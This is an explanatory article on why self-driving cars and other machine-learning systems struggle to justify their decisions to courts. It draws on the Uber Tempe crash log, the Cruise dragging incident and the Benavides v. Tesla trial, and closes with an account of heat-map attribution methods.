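# Why self-driving cars and other machine learning systems struggle to justify their decisions to judges and the public

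## What a justification is and how a self-driving car decides

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates in response to what cameras and other sensors detect on the road. Most of that software now consists of neural networks, which learn their behaviour from recorded examples, whereas older software followed instructions a programmer had written. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Like all cars, they sometimes hurt people, and then a court or the public wants to know why the car acted as it did and whether it was right to. Engineers have built tools to explain why a car acted as it did, mostly for other engineers. Whether the car was right depends on standards of conduct,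 so that question can remain open even after its action has been fully explained.

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is travelling at 25 miles an hour down a clear city street when a sheet of pale plastic blows off a building site. The car brakes hard and stops. A cyclist close behind runs into the back of it and breaks a wrist.

An engineer at the company asks which part of the software produced the braking, and whether more training data would fix it. The passenger wants to know if the car will do it again on the way home. The cyclist asks who will pay. A judge has to decide whether the stop fell short of what the law expects of whoever is responsible for the car, and whether it caused the injury. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, treat such differences largely as a matter of detail. On their account, a simple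 explanation may satisfy a lay user, while an engineer needs a fuller one to debug the system. That works for the passenger but not for the judge, because shortening or simplifying an engineer's explanation doesn't make it answer the legal questions.

An *explanation* is an account of what produced a decision. A *justification* is an account of why the decision was acceptable under a rule or standard that the audience recognises. Suppose the engineers correctly establish that one network gave the plastic sheet a 90 per cent probability of being a child, and that the car braked because it brakes for children. This explains the decision, but lawyers on both sides can use it. The company's lawyer can argue that a careful driver who sees a child-sized shape move into the road brakes first and looks again afterwards. The cyclist's lawyer can argue that a careful driver can tell a child from a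 plastic sheet at that distance, and the company's car could not. To decide which lawyer is right, the judge needs a standard and a way to assess the car's conduct against it, and the engineers' findings provide neither.

A decision can also be justified without an explanation of how it was made. If a real child had run out, hardly anyone would ask how the network arrived at the decision to brake. Some laws deliberately disregard the reasons for an act. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of strict liability, under which a defendant must pay for causing an injury regardless of the reasoning behind the act.

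Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between explanation and justification. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, define an explanation as information presented intelligibly "as a reason or part of a reason" for an outcome, which covers both. They start from the "Molly problem", a scenario devised by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. An empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. Omeiza and colleagues would want an account of what the vehicle observed and of the road rules and signs it acted on. The observations are part of an explanation, while the rules begin to provide a justification. Whether a trained car acts on road rules that anyone could print out depends on how its software is designed.

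### What the law wants from an explanation

People don't owe an explanation for every decision. Doshi-Velez and Kortz, writing for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, report the group's finding that people generally demand one when the decision has affected someone else, when knowing about a mistake would be useful (usually because compensation might follow), and when there is some reason to suspect a mistake. A single odd outcome can be reason enough, as in their example of an autonomous vehicle that veers off an empty road. A car that stops dead on a clear street would raise similar suspicion.

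What the explanation must then contain is narrower than one might expect. It should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the output, which means answering at least one of these questions:

- *What were the main factors in the decision?* For the braking car these might be the shape of the sheet and its movement towards the lane. The cyclist's lawyer will be just as interested in a factor that is missing, such as the cyclist.
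- *Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?* Take the sheet out of the recorded scene, run the software again, and see whether the car drives on.
- *Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or the reverse?* Perhaps the same car passed a similar sheet the day before without slowing. If the only difference was the angle of the sun, that is awkward for the company.

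The question about changing a factor is close to the usual first test of causation in law, which looks for a *but-for cause*, a fact without which the outcome would not have happened. Without the plastic sheet the car would not have braked, and without the braking the wrist would not have been broken. Rerunning the software can test only the first of these links. Many facts pass the but-for test, including the cyclist's short following distance and the wind, so a court still has to choose among them. The test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone, as can easily happen in cars with redundant safety systems. If the main driving network and a backup collision checker would each have stopped the car, removing one of them changes nothing, so neither counts as a but-for cause.

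An answer to any of these questions may also be wrong in a way that the listener can't detect. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually determined the output and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and it can be either one without the other. "The car braked because a child-sized object was moving into its path" is very plausible, but it isn't faithful if the network responded to the hard-edged shadow under the sheet and would have braked for the shadow alone. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that humans, too, are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons for a decision afterwards.

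Engineers can run software again, which gives it an advantage over a human witness. The Harvard group uses this to make faithfulness measurable. The system takes a recorded input *x* and produces an output *ŷ*. An explanation amounts to a simple rule that a person can follow to make a separate prediction, *ỹ*, from the same *x*. The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree on *x* and on slightly changed versions of it. If an engineer erases the shadow but keeps the sheet, and the rule predicts braking while the software drives on, the explanation has failed. Engineers can count how often such failures happen.

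None of this requires looking inside the network. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that explanation is distinct from transparency, since courts don't ask drivers to trace the signals through their neurons. They conclude that the explanations the law asks of humans are, for the most part, technically feasible for AI systems too. But most of their worked examples are decisions such as loans, where the inputs already have names like "income". A car's inputs are pixels, so the names have to come from a later stage of processing.

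### From sensors to brakes

The *driving stack* is the software that turns sensor data into steering and braking. For about two decades, developers built it as a chain of separate programs, each passing a fixed kind of message to the next. Here is the chain, with the messages it might have passed in the case of the plastic sheet.

| Stage | Takes in | Puts out | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
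| Perception | Camera images, laser distance readings (lidar), radar | A list of objects with type, position and speed | Pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, moving left at 2 metres a second |
| Prediction | The object list, its recent history, a map | Likely future paths for each object, with probabilities | Enters the lane within 1.5 seconds: 80 per cent |
| Planning | The predicted paths, the map, the route, traffic rules | A path and speed for the car over the next few seconds | Stop within 12 metres |

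A controller then converts the planned path into wheel angle and brake pressure.

Every message in the right-hand column is readable because a programmer chose its format. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts that in early systems, the record for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. An investigator can trace an error through such a chain of messages to its source, as investigators did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In the invented case, the planner responded sensibly to false information. If its code contained a line such as "brake when a pedestrian's predicted path crosses ours", a lawyer could read that line out in court and argue about it. But even in these systems, once a trained network handled perception, an investigator could read the label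 "pedestrian" but would find no stated reason for it.

Developers moved away from this design because it drove badly in complicated places and was hard to maintain. Waymo calls the old arrangement "modular spaghetti". Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that driving is not a task where one can "just enumerate a set of variables". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said at a conference that his company had liked the modular approach because it was easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". One of his examples, reported by Teslarati, is judging whether animals on the road mean to cross or stay put. When developers dropped the hand-picked variables, they also lost most of the readable messages, which were made of those variables.

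### What is on the road in 2026

An *end-to-end model* is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path with few or no separately readable steps. Tesla's system comes closest to the pure form. According to notes on Elluswamy's October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, the network takes in about 2 billion tokens (small units of data) and outputs two, for the next steering and acceleration. The cameras account for about 1.5 billion of the input tokens, based on seven cameras recording 36 frames a second at 5 million pixels a frame, with 30 seconds of history cut into patches five pixels square. The notes list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges, and Tesla has built tools for inspecting the network, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions.

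This design is still in use. Tesla began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving, the system in its customers' cars, to a first group on 21 November 2026. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) quotes release notes that describe upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) describes a new display that redraws the surrounding street and shows where the car is about to turn or park. The display may well reassure a passenger, but it doesn't explain why the car acted as it did, which is what an injured cyclist would need to know.

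Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the hybrid system its cars use. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, their attributes and *embeddings*, long strings of numbers in a format the network learned during training. A second network, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, this network can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A third network, the decoder, uses the outputs of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. A separate onboard layer checks that path before the car follows it.

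Waymo presents that last layer as its answer to the "black box" and calls it non-negotiable. It checks each proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. For a court, this is the most promising component in any of the current designs, because a broken limit can be named. But the checker is itself AI-based, and Waymo does not say in either post whether it stores the limit that a rejected path broke. It also guards mainly against paths that are dangerous in themselves, and it is unclear whether it would have rejected a hard stop on a clear street.

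Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals take on risk by relying on single end-to-end systems, because "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in making this argument, since it has spent more than 15 years on a slower approach. According to Understanding AI, both camps exaggerate the difference. Waymo trains its three parts together, with error signals running back from the decoder into the other two, and its researcher Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, and that such a system can still have modules. Wayve, a startup that advertises a single network for the whole driving task, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

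The modules help with testing, because Waymo's engineers can take a scene whose contents they know and check that the sensor network finds every object in it. The object list is less useful for justifying a particular decision. In the old chain, the planner received only this list, but the decoder also receives the embeddings. An entry reading "pedestrian, 18 metres" may therefore be an accurate record of what perception put out and still not be the reason the car braked.

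The other newer design is the *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and outputs both text and a planned path. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes the best-documented family. *Training Cars to Reason* reports that NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 takes two seconds of video from each of four cameras, along with text commands and the car's recent positions, and returns written reasoning and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, also outputs a named action, such as "yield", and answers questions about the scene with references to regions of the image. The text before or alongside the path is called a *reasoning trace*, and it is much more like a driver's statement than anything else in this field. NVIDIA describes engineering uses for it, such as curating difficult cases and diagnosing whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action.

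NVIDIA offers Alpamayo as a large "teacher" from which carmakers derive smaller production models, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*, and pairs the end-to-end stack with a parallel, classical safety stack. The model that made the car brake may therefore not be the one that can write reasons. The Chinese carmaker XPeng still labels its second-generation system, due to reach drivers from March 2026 according to Monika, in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*, "vision-language-action". But Internet Info Agency (2026) describes a direct "vision-to-action" design that skips the language step for speed, which makes it an end-to-end model by the definition above.

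Researchers can add readable labels to some parts of an end-to-end system. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several candidate paths and gives each one sub-scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. A log of those scores would show that the car preferred stopping because driving on scored badly for safety. But a trained network produces the safety score, so explaining to a judge why driving on scored badly presents the same difficulty as before.

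### Why there is no rule to quote

A neural network is made of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. For inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*, a unit computes *f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)*, where the *w*s are the weights, *b* is another stored number, and *f* is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In the basic form of training for driving, the weights start at arbitrary values. The training program compares the network's path with the path in a recorded drive, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Flaherty writes in *Enhanced VLA model to support robotaxi development* that Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion such stored numbers.

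Numbers like these make a car brake for child-sized shapes. The behaviour typically depends on a great many of them, and each one also affects other behaviour. Nobody wrote the rule "give way to pedestrians", so even if a company handed over its entire file of weights, a judge would find no line in it to compare with the traffic code.

The Harvard group would reply that human brains contain no such line either. This seems right about explanation, but it helps less with justification. A human driver can name the rule they were following, and lawyers can test that claim in cross-examination. The old planner's rules were written in its code. With a trained network, someone has to infer a rule from its behaviour, and the other side will dispute the inference.

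In *post-hoc explanation*, a separate method does this inferring after the trained model has produced its output, and leaves the model unchanged. The best-known kind, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A reasoning trace is not a post-hoc explanation, because the driving model writes it itself. The advantage of post-hoc explanation is that developers can keep whatever network drives best and add the explanations later. But because a separate method produces them, somebody has to check every explanation for faithfulness to the model.

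Explaining a decision also depends on two practical conditions, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues identified before today's driving models existed. First, the human terms used in the explanation must be chosen in advance, because a system learns to connect pixels with "pedestrian" or "cyclist following closely" only from labeled examples. Lawsuits tend to establish which terms are relevant only after the event. If nobody prepared for "cyclist following closely", nobody can say whether it mattered until someone gathers the examples and trains for it, though a court may draw an inference against the party that could have supplied the information. Second, the system's inputs must be stored. A doctor can usually give some reason for a diagnosis months later, but software retains only what its designers set it to retain, and nobody can rerun a driving decision without the inputs from those few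 seconds.

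## What crash records show and where they stop

Some test cars store far more than a few seconds of input. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software logged when it detected her, how it labelled her, where it predicted she would go and what it planned to do. Uber gave this log to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The board's staff condensed its last ten seconds into a table in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Few public documents record a car's decisions in such detail.

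### Tempe, second by second

The car was a Volvo carrying Uber's sensors and software, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Slightly shortened, the table runs like this:

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
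| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer round it on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
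| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car began to lose speed because it was approaching a planned right turn. It never braked hard for the woman.

Uber's engineers had written rules that explain the apparent back-and-forth in the middle columns. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's tracking history, the earlier positions from which it could work out a direction of travel. It also gave each object a goal based on its label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. The log therefore recorded a woman walking steadily across the road as either standing still or travelling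 up the next lane, depending on how long the latest label had lasted.

Another rule governed the last 1.2 seconds. The engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The operator got no alert when that second began. At 43 mph, the car covered about 63 feet during that second. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

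A juror with no technical training can follow all of this and judge it. Uber said it suppressed the brakes because false alarms might otherwise send the car into violent manoeuvres. The car that stopped for a plastic sheet with a cyclist close behind shows that this worry was reasonable. But Volvo simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done if Uber's system had not switched it off. Assuming perfect sensors, the Volvo system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable. A court assessing whether the design was justified can therefore use written rules, a stated reason for one of them, and evidence of what an alternative would have achieved.

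The system's later steps are easy to follow, but they all depended on how it labelled her, and the public record doesn't fully explain the labels. It doesn't show why the radar processing produced "vehicle" at 5.6 seconds, or why the lidar processing produced "other" and later "bicycle". The NTSB wrote that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. At most, that explains the missing label, but not the wrong ones or their order. It also fits awkwardly with another passage, where the NTSB wrote that the software could predict a mid-block crossing for anyone it kept labelling as a pedestrian. The only other public detail about the labelling is that the classifier combined three kinds of sensor and favoured recent observations.

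The labels were also the hardest part of the log to check. The Volvo's ordinary control modules had recorded 8 to 15 seconds of data on the crash, depending on the module, and investigators used this data to confirm Uber's figures for how the car had moved. But the modules held no record of how Uber's software had classified objects in the road. For that, investigators had only the log and a playback that Uber prepared at their request.

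The board named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking down at her phone, and an attentive person would probably have had time to react. The board also cited Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's choice of crossing place and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The board does not assign legal fault, and a federal statute keeps its reports out of damages suits, so an injured person would have to obtain the underlying log and find an expert to present it.

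### San Francisco: a stop, then a second movement

The record of the Cruise crash, which happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, is less complete, although the car was a commercial robotaxi with nobody on board. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence of events from that analysis and a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

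The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal. The robotaxi accelerated towards her as she walked through its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stopped in front of the Nissan, blocked by oncoming traffic. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 2.9 seconds. At 2.0 seconds the robotaxi's software stopped tracking her, and it detected her only intermittently afterwards.

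The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided her if it had braked at that instant. It sent its braking and steering commands about half a second later, struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, then a twentieth of a second later began moving towards the side of the road, dragging her for 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The second movement is the most shocking part of the case and also the easiest to explain. The collision detector had registered a side impact, so the software tried to pull the car over out of traffic. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. In its summary of the findings, Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the map didn't show that the car was already in the outermost lane. When a wheel began to spin against the woman's body, the software entered a degraded mode and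 stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent also partly explained why the detector got the impact wrong, which no one did for the labels in Tempe. The detector relied on tracking from just before the collision, and at such close range the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar. But an onboard camera had captured the Nissan hitting her, and the software still lost track of her. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout the drag, and the software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. The public analysis doesn't explain why those images had so little effect.

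Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Uber's system had reported none in Tempe either. An investigation can find no malfunction even after a terrible crash if the design worked as intended. The argument in court then has to be about whether the design was acceptable.

Koopman makes that argument using standards from outside the car. California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to reduce speed or take other action as necessary. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane. Koopman calls this a potential violation, though Cruise could have pointed to the words "as necessary". Koopman also objects that Exponent kept changing the driver it compared the car with. Exponent credited the car with a machine's precise predictions when it accelerated towards her, but excused its late braking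 because a human could not have reacted so fast. As for the car then dragging her, Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. A court could use that concession without knowing anything about the network.

The law firm's report stated that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan driver. Koopman accepts this as "narrowly true". But the injuries from the dragging would also not have happened if the self-driving car had not pulled over, so the but-for test does little to divide responsibility between the two drivers.

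Regulators had to rely on Cruise to tell them what its records contained. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings that day with federal, state and city officials, Cruise staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and waited for questions. Bad internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards them. Because Cruise commissioned both outside reports, Koopman recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible.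 The redactions cover even the direction in which the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her.

### What the law makes a car remember

Uber and Cruise had detailed logs mainly because their engineers needed them. The law requires much less recording. The oldest legal requirements cover the event data recorder, a small memory, often in the airbag controller, that saves readings such as speed, braking, accelerator position and seat-belt use when a crash triggers it. The European Union and China require one in new passenger cars. US federal rules, in Part 563 of the vehicle safety regulations, let manufacturers choose whether to install one but specify what it must store if they do. These rules have long required five seconds of data from before the crash. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, and initially set a compliance date of September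 2027.

These recorders were designed around human drivers, so regulators have added a separate log for automated driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a serious failure. China's standard GB 44497-2024, which has applied to new automated models since January 2026, requires more, including some information about the car's surroundings. Part 563 has no such requirements, but California requires autonomous vehicles to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form that cannot be overwritten, and requires the data to be preserved for three years.

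Apart from the Californian sensor data and part of the Chinese log, these records mostly show who was driving and how the car moved. Those facts can decide a case. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, by pressing the accelerator to the floor. But nobody needs a recorder to learn who was driving a robotaxi. In the case of the cyclist who ran into the back of the braking car, a standard event recorder would confirm that the car stopped hard from 25 mph, which both sides already know.

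### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's cars upload far more data than these rules require, and a lawsuit in Florida showed how hard it can be for an injured person to obtain it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S at about 62 mph in Key Largo, with Autopilot steering and his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

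According to Electrek (2025), within about three minutes of the crash the car had combined its video and other data into a single file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla. The car then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an augmented video, which shows what the software detected and planned on top of the camera footage.

The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers, failed to find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, with a trial approaching, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a hacker known as greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and within minutes found the key data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received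 the snapshot moments after the crash.

Whether Tesla hid the crash data is disputed. Electrek calls the company's conduct deception, and Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) quotes a police investigator's testimony that a Tesla lawyer offered to tell him what to write in his request for data. An Autopilot manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in the central database. But in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found negligence and was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She denied the plaintiffs' request for a default judgment and ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data. She ruled three months before the trial, though she already had depositions to consider.

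The recovered data showed some of what happened very clearly. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot "aborted" with a visual alert but no stated cause. Even who was driving remained partly unresolved, because the two sides disagreed over whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

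At the trial, the jury watched an augmented video that greentheonly had made from the data. It showed the software detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the truck. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that this was "amazingly helpful" evidence that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn its driver that the road was ending. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so Tesla's argument depended instead on McGee's admission that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, away.

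The video could not show why the car did nothing about the objects it had detected, but the plaintiffs won without that explanation. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never conclusively said emergency braking should have triggered. Much of their case concerned choices that people at Tesla had made, which jurors could judge without understanding the network. These included letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for, according to the manual, and doing little about a driver whom the system had locked out for inattention 23 times in three months.

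The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla was ordered to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued, among other things, that the court should not have admitted the evidence about its handling of the data. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit and includes a July 2026 brief in which business groups urged the court to throw out the verdict.

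Public trials of this kind remain rare. Chen (2026) reports in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* that Tesla reached a settlement over a 2023 death in Arizona, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another in September. When a case settles, the public usually doesn't see the crash data or hear experts argue over it.

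The division of blame in McGee's case doesn't carry over directly to a driverless car, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system and McGee accepted that watching the road had been his job. Without a driver, the question is whether the car should have reacted in time, rather than whether a person could have, which makes the missing reason more important. The problem with the data carries over completely, because the manufacturer designs, receives and indexes the log and owns the tools that make it readable. Whatever the law entitles an injured person to demand, a demand is of little use if the company believes it has nothing to hand over. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that the same recovery would fail after a crash today.

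### The Tempe table for an end-to-end model

Suppose the Uber car had run on a single end-to-end network. An investigator who tried to fill in the board's table would get roughly this:

| Entry in the table | What an end-to-end model would leave |
|---|---|
| Time and speed | The same figures |
| Label | Blank, unless developers had trained the network to output labels too |
| Predicted path of the pedestrian | Blank, with the same exception |
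| Planned path of the car | A series of points, such as straight on at 44 mph |
| Reason for the response | Blank, unless a separate rule had intervened |

The rows for 2.6 and 2.5 seconds would be almost identical, with the car going straight at 44.6 mph and not braking. In the real table, those rows show the software treating the woman first as a stationary bicycle and then as one riding up the next lane, so a reader can tell that it had just discarded her tracking history. An end-to-end network might make a similar mistake and lose track of her movement whenever her outline changed, but the log would not record it. The engineers would also have no written rule to correct, so they would have to retrain the network and test whether the behaviour had gone.

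Developers can fill some of the blanks with additional outputs, but the planned path may not depend on them, as with Waymo's object list. In Uber's software, the label was an input to the path prediction, so a wrong label explained a wrong prediction. In an end-to-end network, the label column could read "pedestrian" in every row while the car drove on at 44 mph. That would look terrible in court, but it still wouldn't show why the car drove on. The Benavides jurors saw something similar when they watched a car detect a pedestrian and plan a path through the truck beside her.

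An end-to-end system can save its input so that engineers can run the decision again. Even this takes more storage than any of the recording rules above seem designed for. According to the notes on Ashok Elluswamy's 2025 talk, Tesla's network takes in 30 seconds of video history. To repeat a decision made 5.6 seconds before impact, an engineer would need video from the last 35.6 seconds before impact, which is longer than California's minimum. By the camera figures in those notes, 30 seconds of video contains about 38 billion pixels, and compressing them could change them enough to alter the output. The engineer would also need the exact version of the weights that was in the car that day. The engineer could then erase the bicycle from the video and see whether the car would still drive on, or measure which pixels the planned path depended on.

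## Heat maps and importance scores

*Feature attribution* is the usual way to measure how much an output depended on each pixel. Engineers overlay the scores on the camera image, using warm colours for high values, and call the result a heat map or saliency map. For the car that stopped for a plastic sheet, the map might have a bright patch on the sheet. A lawyer could show this map to a jury without explaining neural networks.

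These methods need a single number to explain, but a driving network outputs a path, so someone has to choose how to turn the path into a number. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the planned path moves when the images are changed. An expert in a case about braking might prefer the planned deceleration, and could get a different heat map from the same network. For simplicity, suppose from here on that the network outputs a braking score *f(x)* for each image *x*, and that the car brakes if the score exceeds 0.5.

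### From a braking score to a heat map

A *gradient map* shows how much the braking score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. Training already calculates how the network's error changes with each weight. Carrying the same calculation back to the pixels gives the gradient, *∂f/∂xⱼ*, for every pixel *j* in one pass. But a tiny change may make no difference when the score is already near its maximum. If the score is 0.99 because a pedestrian fills the lane, brightening one pixel of her coat does almost nothing, so the map may be nearly blank where she stands.

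*Grad-CAM* starts from a layer further inside the network. It suits networks whose later layers hold a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some pattern in the image, such as wheels or legs. The program first calculates how the braking score changes with every cell of every grid. It averages these gradients over each grid *Aₖ* to get a weight *αₖ* for that grid. Then it multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

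*map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)*

The heat map looks like a smooth blob when it is stretched over the photograph. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to pictures of hands, using a grid of 14 by 14 cells that each cover 16 by 16 pixels. Those maps can't show where one finger ends and the next begins. On a street, a map that coarse might not separate the plastic sheet from the shadow under it.

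*Integrated Gradients* deals with the nearly blank map by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The engineer picks a baseline image *x′*, often plain black, and fades gradually from the baseline to the real image. The score for pixel *j* is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by how much the pixel changed:

*IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα*

Here *α* runs from 0 (the black image) to 1 (the real one). The scores for all the pixels add up to *f(x) − f(x′)*, the difference between the two braking scores. But the individual scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, the first bracket is zero for any pixel that is black in the photograph, so a pedestrian's black coat gets a score of zero, however strongly it affects the braking.

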